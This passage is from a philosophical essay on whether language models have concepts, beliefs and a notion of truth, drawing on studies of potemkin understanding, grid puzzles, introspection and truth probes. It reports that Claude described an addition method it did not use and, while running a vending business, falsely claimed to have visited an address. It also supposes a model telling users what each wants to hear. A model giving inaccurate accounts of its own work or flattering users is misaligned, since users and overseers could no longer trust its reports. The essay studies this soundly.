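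Their first reply is that the feature affects what the model does. When researchers fixed it at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The edits to the Othello board support this reply more precisely, because they changed the predicted moves just as a different board would. But having the right effects is not enough for having a concept, since the wire between a smoke detector and its alarm carries a signal that varies with smoke and makes the alarm sound, yet has no concept of smoke.

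The second reply concerns mistakes. If someone has a concept, there must be a difference between applying it correctly and incorrectly. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can judge whether the system applies it correctly. Others appeal to function. A heart's function is to pump blood because hearts were selected for pumping, and a heart that fails to pump is defective. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training is also a kind of selection, which preserves internal states because they help the network predict correctly. If a state has acquired the function of representing that the opponent has a piece on D3, it is in error if it occurs when D3 is empty.

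This answers the objection that nothing inside a network can be right or wrong. It would not satisfy Sellars or Brandom, who would ask what the network infers from D3 being the opponent's. The network does use this to predict that E3 is legal, but the comparisons of boards suggest that it infers little else, so at best it has a very thin concept.

It is also unclear what the concept would be a concept of. Like Ingrid's chess computer, the Othello network would do just as well with coloured lamps in place of discs, if the lamps followed the same rules. Its training history would not settle whether it represented discs or lamps, because both games would produce identical lists of moves. It would be better to credit the network with the concept of a square that belongs to the player whose turn it is, which fits both games.

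This may limit AlphaZero less than it seems to. A piece is a rook mostly because of how the rules allow it to move, and AlphaZero had those rules from the start. It could not know that a rook is a small wooden tower, but people can play blindfold chess without thinking about that.

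## Language models whose definitions do not match their use of a concept

AlphaZero can show what it has learned only through its moves. Language models can define almost any concept on request, and most of their definitions are good. But a model may be unable to apply a concept it can define, unlike the chicken sexers, who could sort chicks by sex but couldn't fully explain how.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The model correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but when the researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme. When they asked whether the words rhymed, it seemed to recognise that they did not. The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*,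 after the villages of Russian legend that had facades but no houses behind them.

### When is an exam for people a fair test of a machine?

A teacher can use a few questions to test whether pupils understand haiku, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

Mancoridis and colleagues turn this into a definition. An *interpretation* of a concept is a function that labels every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid, and one interpretation is correct. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they have the correct interpretation. Suppose, for simplicity, that people can understand "haiku" in just the first three ways listed here:

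| Interpretation | "A haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 | A poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| The middle line has eight syllables | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| Any three short lines will do | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| Not open to people | Valid | Invalid | Valid |

The definition is a keystone for people, since only someone with the correct interpretation accepts it. But a machine with the interpretation in the last row would also accept it, and would then get both poems wrong. So a test made for people is valid for machines if machines misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. (It would be enough for every machine misunderstanding to be one that people can also have.)

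This explains why an observer may reasonably demand more from a model than from a pupil who gives the same answer. The weak point is the assumption that a definition is a keystone even for people, since it was not one for the beginner with the bird book.

### Testing 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models wrote 224 definitions, and the researchers judged 94.2% of them correct. They were fairly strict, since a definition of a Shakespearean sonnet had to give the rhyme scheme and mention iambic pentameter. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

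| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generating | Construct a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Complete a haiku with a missing part | 0.40 | 40% |

The models had their lowest error rate on classification, even though the figure reported for it is the highest. A model that guessed would classify half the examples correctly, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 mean "no better than guessing".

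They also tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken interpretation of a concept or no consistent interpretation at all. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. After halving the reported scores, which had been doubled, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves in over 30% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did so in about 2%. Yet it got 39% of the generating tasks wrong, so a model can be almost perfectly consistent and still misapply a concept.

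In a third test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. Claude invented a family reunion at which someone says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It correctly answered that the two speakers were third cousins, but then graded this answer as wrong. Overall, the grade disagreed with the answer in 31% of cases. In each of these cases either the answer or the grade was wrong, and both may be wrong in some cases where they agree. The researchers therefore call their rate a lower bound, although the figure they report, 0.62, is again doubled.

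### Do people do the same?

Critics replied that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study included no people for comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues concede that reciting the quadratic formula might not convince us that a student understands it. They therefore tried larger keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. This improved the models' later performance only modestly. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that was right 90% of the time would pass about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

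*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested people on a related task. 195 Americans solved 80.8% of a set of problems and judged other solutions about as accurately. On the hardest kind of solution to judge, their accuracy fell to 74.5%. This gap of 6.3 percentage points was far smaller than the gaps for reasoning models, which gives some support to the claim that people's abilities are more closely linked than models' abilities. However, solving problems and judging solutions are not the same as defining and applying concepts.

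The framework also cannot account for slips. An interpretation gives each example one fixed label, so by definition someone with the correct interpretation cannot give a wrong answer. But Jones could mean addition and still forget to carry. We have to ask a model the same question more than once to find out whether its mistakes are slips.

### Consistency in newer models

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98% of single answers right, but they averaged 85.8% when a group counted only if the model answered all four questions correctly four times each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single answers and 92.4% on groups.

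Astra failed a few questions almost every time and answered nearly all the others reliably. As a result, it got all 16 answers right more often than the 70% or so expected if its mistakes had been spread at random (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failures had them on only one question. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the neighbouring ones, although a model that lacked the concept should have failed those too.

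About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, for example by miscounting keys bunched on a ring. Someone who miscounts overlapping keys may still know what a key is. Another 8% look more like potemkins, because the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was asked. For example, it would give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even when the riddle's crucial condition had been changed.

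Kelly and colleagues also found that human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64) across 19 types of question. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, whereas counting objects was easy for people and hard for models. This is good evidence for the premise that models do not go wrong in the same ways as people, though the exact figure is unreliable because the researchers had selected questions that made earlier models fail.

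People also made mistakes, answering the first question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time. Nobody asked them all four variants four times, but if their mistakes had been random, they would have got all 16 right only about one time in five. Missing some of the 16 would not show that they lacked the concept.

A closer successor to the 2025 study is *PotARCin*, by Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026). It uses puzzles that show a few pairs of coloured grids, from which the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Besides solving the puzzle, a model had to:

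1. write a program that states the rule,
2. judge whether five new pairs follow it,
3. make up a pair of its own,
4. repair a faulty pair, and
5. work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89% of the ordinary puzzles. But these three and two other models succeeded on all five further tasks for only 21 to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles the researchers wrote, no model scored above 8%. The models mostly ran with little reasoning effort, and the researchers did not formally study how people would do.

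They report that when a model's program was correct but its answer to another task was wrong, the answer fitted the program 21.1% of the time. A low rate is expected, because a wrong answer can hardly fit a correct rule. Some agreement was possible because a program only had to handle the puzzle's own examples to count as correct. The result shows that the models' mistakes did not usually come from faithfully following a bad program, but it does not show how often the models made mistakes.

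In a more informative experiment, they retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed all five tasks. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when given the same task five times. So there was some extra conflict between stating the rule and using it in different ways, but most of the failures would have appeared through repetition alone.

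*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) also found inconsistency within a single kind of task. It tested models on 1,600 generated grid puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, with ten test grids per puzzle. The best model, which anyone can download, got 63% of the grids right on average, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The models' internal representations grouped the puzzles mainly by what happens to the objects, such as moving or changing colour, and much less by the 16 concepts.

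Newer models also have trouble recognising good definitions. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) gave five models thousands of definitions from an international standard, along with subtly falsified versions. Most of the models caught most of the false definitions but also rejected many correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was instead too lenient. Some rejections may have been fair criticism of clumsy wording, but a model that can write a definition may not be able to judge one.

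### Right answers from unexpected rules

A model can also apply a concept successfully while stating a rule that no person would have in mind. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models to solve grid puzzles and state the rules they had found. In one puzzle, the solver had to pick the colour in the middle of a row. The colours were represented by numbers that served only as labels, but Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the numbers that occurred least often and taking the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer.

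OpenAI's o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct answers, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people saw coloured grids while the models received numbers, and the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave. But in over 90% of the cases they checked, the model's answer followed from the rule it stated. Claude's stated rule therefore matched its answer, and both differed from the concept the puzzle was meant to test.

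When the researchers showed the models the puzzles as images, the gap reversed. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but solved only 29%. Anyone who looked only at its answers would have underestimated how often it had found the rule.

*CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments for comparing models with people, includes a simpler case. Given the numbers 15, 39 and 35, only 2 of 11 people thought that 41 was likely to belong with them. Three recent models answered yes every time, because all the numbers were odd. The models used the first simple rule that fitted, while people also considered how similar the numbers were. The researchers chose this example because the disagreement was so stark, so it doesn't show how common such disagreements are.

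Models don't always differ from people in this way. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave models a task in which people had learned an invented word, such as "wudsy", from labelled examples. The word might mean "blue or small but not both". The models' answers matched people's at least as well as the best earlier theory did, although that theory had logical concepts such as "and" and "not" built in. This suggests that a test made for people may be fair to a model for some concepts and unfair for others.

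### Sorting without being able to state the rule

Reber's participants sorted letter strings without being able to say how, and some models have done something similar. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) introduced a set of tests called ArticulateRules. A model sees texts labelled according to a simple rule, such as whether they contain the word "lizard". It labels new texts, then has to state the rule, either by choosing it from a list or by writing it in its own words.

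The researchers trained GPT-3 until it got at least 95% of the labels right on ten of these tasks, including on texts unlike those in its training. It still could not state seven of the ten rules, even after further training on correct explanations. GPT-4 was much better at stating rules, so this was not a general limit on language models.

Asking for an explanation can also interfere with sorting. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) found that models generally classified images less accurately when they also had to give a formal explanation. One model's accuracy on a set of textures, however, rose from 76.4% to 86.1%. To find out whether a model can apply a concept, an observer should therefore test that without also asking for an explanation.

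Success on ArticulateRules would not prove that a model knew how it had sorted the texts. The model sees the same labelled examples when it states the rule, so it could work out the rule from them, just as we could, even if it had sorted the texts by some other method.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic found a clear case of this in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

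This account described a correct way to add, but not the way the model had added. The model probably learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain the school method, but learned to add by whatever means helped it predict the right number, with nothing forcing the two to match.

The mismatch is not evidence that Claude lacked the concept of addition. If Jones estimated a sum in his head and then recited the method his teacher taught him, Smith would have no reason to think Jones was quadding. But Jones's authority extends to what he means by "plus", not to the processes in his brain, and there is no reason to give a model more authority than Jones.

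### Can a model report anything that an outsider couldn't?

To find out whether a model's reports about itself draw on more than the evidence available to outsiders, we need to compare them with the predictions of an outsider who has that evidence. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether it would choose a short-term or a long-term benefit. They trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and had it predict the same answers. The first model's predictions were more accurate, but only on simple tasks.

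This shows that the model had some advantage over the outsider, but the advantage need not involve much self-knowledge. The model might simply have worked out what it would answer and reported the result, as a person can predict what they would order in a restaurant without knowing why they like fish.

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no such advantage in 2025, when they tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. They compared each model's statements about sentences with the probabilities it assigned to them. A model's statements predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. The models could judge grammar well, but apparently without using information specific to themselves.

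In an experiment published the same year, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with a concept and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, so no outsider could have identified the concept from the text. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It sometimes did so before the concept had affected its writing, so in those cases it couldn't have found out by reading its own words.

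This is better evidence of access to an internal state than a fluent explanation would be. However, a model that notices a concept one time in five does not report its internal states reliably, and noticing that a concept is active is much easier than knowing how it applies that concept. Even if Claude could detect that something had made it think of arithmetic, its description of carrying the 1 could still be wrong.

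### How much is a definition worth?

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, say that a person or machine understands a subject if it answers questions about it well on average and almost never gives a ridiculous answer. The second condition takes a lot of testing to check. To have a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, a system can give one at most about once in 2,000 questions. They say we value explanations because a good one can shorten the test, since someone who can explain one answer should be able to answer many similar questions.

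This works only if the system would answer those questions in line with its explanation. We can usually assume this of people, at least when they put the explanation in their own words. A child who works out that a haiku has 17 syllables in three lines has probably counted the syllables in a few haiku. If she has just copied the definition from the board, we should ask her to write a haiku.

A language model has had far more opportunity than a person to memorize definitions, since its training data contain countless definitions of familiar concepts. In the 2025 study, the models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly but then failed between a quarter and two fifths of the tasks that required applying them. Because nearly all the definitions were correct, they do little to distinguish models that can apply a concept from those that can't. A wrong definition might be more informative, but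 Burge's patient and most of Næss's interviewees show that it wouldn't be conclusive either.

A definition is better evidence of understanding if the model could not have copied it. The grid puzzles and "wudsy" are useful because the model has to find the rule before it can state it. Even then, an observer should test the model on cases where likely misunderstandings would give different answers from the stated rule. If a model says that a haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, the observer should next ask whether a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 is a haiku.

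## Whether language models have beliefs and a concept of truth

A chatbot that says a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is not a haiku has passed a good test of whether it can apply the concept of a haiku. It is harder to say whether the chatbot believes that the poem is not a haiku, or understands what it would mean for that belief to be true. On Dennett's view, it has whatever beliefs we have to attribute to it to predict it reliably. But to apply this view to a chatbot, we first have to decide what we want to predict.

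### Three things to predict

Suppose Ingrid asks a chatbot to play a lighthouse keeper in 1890, then asks the keeper how he would get an urgent message to the mainland.

Ingrid might want to predict a language model's next word. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, explains that a bare language model only assigns probabilities to what might come next in a piece of text. After "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it will favour "Neil Armstrong", and after a sentence about Frodo Baggins going home, "the Shire". To predict these words, Ingrid should think about what people tend to write. If the text is a letter from someone who thinks NASA faked the Moon landings, she should expect the model to continue with similar claims. So if the bare model has any beliefs, they are probably about text.

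Ingrid might instead want to predict what the lighthouse keeper will say. He will probably suggest flags or the supply boat, and he won't suggest email, because nobody in 1890 had heard of it. She can predict him very well by working out what such a man would believe and want, even though he is fictional.

Or she might want to predict what the chatbot will do regardless of which part it is playing. If she says she has really cut her hand and needs help, the chatbot will probably drop the part and tell her to see a doctor. In predicting this, she attributes beliefs and desires to whatever stays the same from one part to the next.

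No single set of beliefs works for all three predictions. The keeper has never heard of a computer, the chatbot can fix a program, and the bare model would continue a keeper's diary as readily as a programming manual.

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) recommend asking "Does S understand T?" and saying exactly what S and T are. S might be language models in general, one trained model, that model with a web browser, or the model together with the person prompting it. T might be English grammar or a particular patient. We also have to choose a standard for understanding. Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP consults a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. LOOK-UP understands falling better if understanding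 means doing well on that test, but EQUATION does if it means having the right structure inside. Someone who cares only about performance can still prefer EQUATION, by testing both programs on times that are not in the table.

### From the bare model to the agent

Shanahan argued for caution by distinguishing a bare model from the system built around it. In his example, Alice asks Bob and then a simple chatbot which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Alice may casually say that both knew. But Bob understands that Alice is asking him something, and if she doubts him he can look at a map or ask somebody else. The model inside the chatbot only computes which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is different from knowing that a statement is true, because "twinkle twinkle little" is not a statement. Shanahan concluded that the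 bare model has no notion of truth or falsehood, and that even the chatbot does not properly have beliefs, because it "does not inhabit the world we human language-users share".

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from what a model's training rewards to what the model can do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the redescription fallacy. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet we often track the truth because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. Similarly, learning some physics might help a model predict the next line of a physics textbook.

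Shanahan (2024) has since explained, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, that he was asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and did not mean to reduce chatbots to word prediction. He thinks the word applies most naturally in a scene where one person asks whether a pot is full of water, and another walks over, looks in and reports back. A chatbot that handles only text cannot do this. But as we let it see pictures, fetch web pages, run programs and finally control a robot, we need fewer reservations about saying that it believes things.

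This seems right, and it makes his original argument a much weaker objection to today's agents than to the chatbots of 2022. If an agent reports that a program works, then runs it, sees it fail and withdraws the report, it has done something very like looking in the pot.

### Who is playing the lighthouse keeper?

In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues proposed that we think of chatbots as playing roles. If a chatbot plays a keeper, we can say that the keeper believes a storm is coming without claiming that anything real believes it, as we can with a character in a novel.

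This is a sensible way to treat much of what chatbots say about themselves. In 2025 Anthropic had a version of Claude run a vending business in its offices. Claude claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would wear "a blue blazer and a red tie" to deliver goods to customers. This stated intention was no guide to what it would do. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, adds that people constantly write about their feelings, so a model trained on their writing would talk about feelings whether or not it had any.

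But Shevlin thinks that role-play cannot fully explain a chatbot's behaviour, because a role normally has someone playing it. When an actor shouts, we can explain it by his real intention to seem angry. If a chatbot has no real beliefs or intentions, we need another explanation of why it is so easy to predict its behaviour by treating it as if it had them.

One might answer that the explanation lies in the millions of people who wrote the training text. Shevlin compares this to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing after seeing only part of what the others drew, and the result can look striking although nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison suits early models, which drifted from one voice to another. It fits a modern assistant less well, because the assistant takes in new information and keeps to a purpose over a long task.

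The lighthouse keeper raises the same difficulty. To keep email out of his answers, the system has to distinguish what existed in 1890 from what exists now, so it must in some way register facts that the keeper doesn't believe. This does not prove that the system has beliefs, but it is a reason to look for them in the system rather than in the character it plays.

Shevlin suggests that chatbots may be minimal agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He regards belief as a "shallow" concept, which we apply based on stable behaviour, and nausea as a "deep" one, because it depends on a particular kind of body. He also thinks belief comes in degrees. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but often fail to work out what else would follow, and some philosophers place their state halfway between believing and imagining. On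 such a scale, Claude's claim about the blazer would be much further from belief than a coding agent's record of which tests have failed.

### One agent or many?

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) also considers coding agents, which divide a task into steps, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. A natural explanation of this behavior is that the agents have beliefs about the code and want to do what the user asked.

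The two philosophers mention that users set the agents' goals and that many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Neither seems a strong reason to deny that the agents have beliefs, since employees also pursue other people's goals, and someone who will forget today's conversation can still believe things during it. A more serious problem they mention is that a slight change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour. If so, an observer may find no stable set of beliefs to attribute.

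One of two replies Goldstein and Levinstein consider is that each conversation may create a new agent. The agent playing chess today would want to win and have no interest in the poem that another agent wrote yesterday. We could then still attribute beliefs to these agents, but we could not learn anything from a single conversation about what "Claude" or "ChatGPT" believes in general.

Alternatively, a single agent may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without believing them all. But this goal could be used to explain anything, much as one could explain why Dennett's lectern stays put by saying that it wants to. The goal is worth attributing only if it leads to predictions that could fail. For example, the model should give opposite answers to two users with opposite opinions, but act on the same answer each time it works alone on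 a task that depends on it.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive, but Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever do not. According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever argue that chatbots have beliefs and intentions because they plainly answer questions, and answering a question involves both. But anyone who doubts that a chatbot has beliefs will also doubt that it answers questions in the sense that requires beliefs.

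### Are a chatbot's words meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go much further than Shanahan. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say that her statement was false, although it would have been true if "bat" had meant a cricket bat, as her listeners naturally assumed. So her intention seems to have determined what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that most speakers could not state the conventions of their language. Sita's intention can be implicit, and consist in her speaking because of a thought about a flying mammal.

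They deny that language models have even implicit intentions. Before a model processes any text, software cuts it into pieces called tokens and gives each a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether the text is about caves or cricket. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so if it has implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens go together.

However, the number is the same only at the start. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network updates its representation of a word to reflect the words before it. "Bat" can soon be represented very differently after a paragraph about caves than after one about cricket. If this difference decides whether the model suggests a wildlife rescuer or a new bat handle, it plays much of the role of Sita's unspoken intention. Researchers could test this by altering the representation and seeing whether the advice changes.

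Other critics doubt that the speaker's intentions matter so much. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Even if she knows nothing else about Peano, she has still said something false about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model can refer to Peano in the same way, by picking up the name from a community that uses it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor. Steffen Koch answers that models need no such intention, because their designers built them to continue existing patterns of use.

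People can learn from a chatbot's output, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept. But if their view is right, a chatbot that writes "That isn't true" would not have called anything untrue. An observer would then need evidence from inside the model that it distinguishes truth from falsehood.

### Looking for truth inside a model

In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that language models represent true and false statements in different *directions*. The simplest way to find such a direction is to run many sentences through a model, average the activations for the true ones, do the same for the false ones, and subtract:

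truth direction = average(true) − average(false)

If a model had only two activations, and they averaged (3, 5) for true sentences and (1, 5) for false ones, the difference would be (2, 0), so only the first activation would help tell truth from falsehood. A real model has thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that this method works reasonably well, and that probes for truth are most accurate in a model's middle layers.

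High accuracy is not enough to show that a probe has found a model's representation of truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained earlier probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of which contained "not". In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report that when they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even for probes trained on other negated sentences. The probes had found a property that usually accompanied truth in the original sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many properties do, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

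They therefore propose four requirements for an internal state to count as something like a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
2. *Coherence*: it treats a sentence and its negation as opposites, doesn't depend on phrasing, and extends to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
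3. *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers.
4. *Use*: the model relies on it to produce its output.

Coherence alone would not rule out popular opinion, because people who believe that penguins can't fly generally also disbelieve that they can, but testing for it can rule out cruder substitutes for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein ask what we would make of a model that seemed to believe that seven is larger than two but not that two is smaller than or equal to seven. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) discusses almost exactly this case, in which probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on "larger than" sentences got only 7% of "smaller than" sentences right in a model with 13 billion parameters, and 55% in one with 70 billion. A score of 7% is far worse than guessing, and is what one would expect if the smaller model's probe had mostly learned to check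 whether the larger number came first.

When the researchers trained probes on both kinds of sentence, that trick no longer worked. The new probes correctly classified 97% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words in both models, whereas a classifier given only the wording got 49% right. So the models contained something more general than word order, and the first set of examples had been too narrow for the probes to find it.

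Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the result also depends on which layer of the model is probed. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means every answer is backwards. In layers 4 to 10 of a model with 32 layers, the probes scored close to 1 on these sentences but close to 0 on their negations. These probes may have learned only that "Paris" goes with "France". In the middle layers, the same method also worked for negations.

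In one of their tests, a late-layer probe trained only on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 scored 0.96 on statements about cities. This score is hard to explain by anything the sums and the statements have in common except being true or false. Bao and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

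But the direction doesn't work everywhere. A probe trained on whether two cities were both in a country scored only 0.57 on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was present in another form. For simple facts, asking the model "Is the following correct?" before the sentence changed the direction almost entirely. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters, so the direction may be more consistent in the largest models.

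They also did not test use, but Marks and Tegmark did, and reported that shifting a model's activations along the direction could make it treat false statements as true. This is the same kind of evidence as the edits to the Othello network's representation of the board. Together, these studies make it likely that language models have something that tracks truth over a fair range of simple statements, though it is less coherent and uniform than we would expect a person's beliefs to be.

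### When does the last ferry leave?

A model might still be tracking what people commonly say rather than what is true, since most of the sentences in these experiments are true and widely accepted. We can separate the two by returning to the ferry that Ingrid's sister was wrong about.

We give a model a folder of documents. In 40 messages, islanders tell each other that the last ferry leaves at 11:40. The harbour log records it leaving at 10:40 every night, but a repair note says that the harbour clock is half an hour slow. So the ferry leaves at 11:10, a time that appears nowhere in the folder. We then use a probe trained on facts about other subjects, including negations and opposites, to see which of three sentences the model marks as true:

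| Sentence | If the model marks it as true, it may be following |
|---|---|
| The last ferry leaves at 11:40 | What everyone says |
| The last ferry leaves at 10:40 | What the official record says |
| The last ferry leaves at 11:10 | What is true |

We should repeat this with folders in which the islanders or the log are right, so that the model can't succeed by always rejecting them. In one version, we should also tell the model that the folder comes from a novel. It should still be able to say when the ferry leaves in the story, but it should no longer mark the sentence as true of any real ferry. If it still marks the sentence as true of a real ferry, it is tracking what follows from the text.

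If the model marks 11:40 as true, it may have failed to allow for the slow clock rather than followed popular opinion in general. Poulis and colleagues' results also suggest that a probe trained on simple facts may not work after several steps of reasoning. We should therefore check that the model can work out the time when asked directly.

Next we test whether the model uses what it marks as true. A passenger who lives 20 minutes from the harbour asks when to set out, and the model answers 10:50 at the latest. We shift its activations so that it marks 11:40 as true and 11:10 as false, and ask again. If it now answers 11:20, its advice depends on what we changed. Millière and Buckner describe a similar test for mistakes, using singular and plural verbs. If the model had wrongly answered 11:20 without our interference, we could check whether it had marked 11:40 as true, and whether correcting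 that also corrected the advice. If so, we would have good reason to say that the model had been *wrong* about the ferry, and being able to be wrong is part of having a belief.

A model that passed all these tests would have something close to a belief that the ferry leaves at 11:10. But it might still lack the concept of truth, because it could keep track of ferries, as a vervet may keep track of leopards, without thinking about whether what anyone says is true.

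To have a concept of truth, a language model has to pass tests like the ones Ingrid passed. It should say, as she did, that her sister's statement was not true. Suppose a file contains the sentence "Tonight's ferry leaves from the north pier." If we tell an agent only that the sentence in that file is true, it should send the passenger to the north pier.

The model's training text contains many examples of people using "true" in these ways, so its right answers could be imitation. The same edit can help test this. After we make the model mark 11:40 as true, it should say that the sister's statement was true, but its answers about what she said, what she believed and how sure she was should not change. That result would connect the model's use of "true" to the state that guides its advice, and would separate truth from belief and confidence.

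The agent should also be able to apply the word "true" to its own past statements. Suppose it checks the departures page and finds that the ferry has been leaving at 11:05 all week. It should say that what it told the passenger was not true, and warn her. But if the company changed the timetable only this morning, the agent should say that its advice was true at the time but no longer is. A system for which "true" meant only "what I now accept" would treat the two cases alike.

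Finally, we could ask the chatbot to play an islander who has never seen the log and insists it is true that the last ferry leaves at 11:40. If the chatbot still internally marks 11:40 as false while writing his lines, and afterwards tells the passenger to be there by 11:10, we can attribute the mistake to the islander and the belief to the chatbot. If its internal marking changes whenever it takes a new part, we would have found only the characters' beliefs and none of the chatbot's own.
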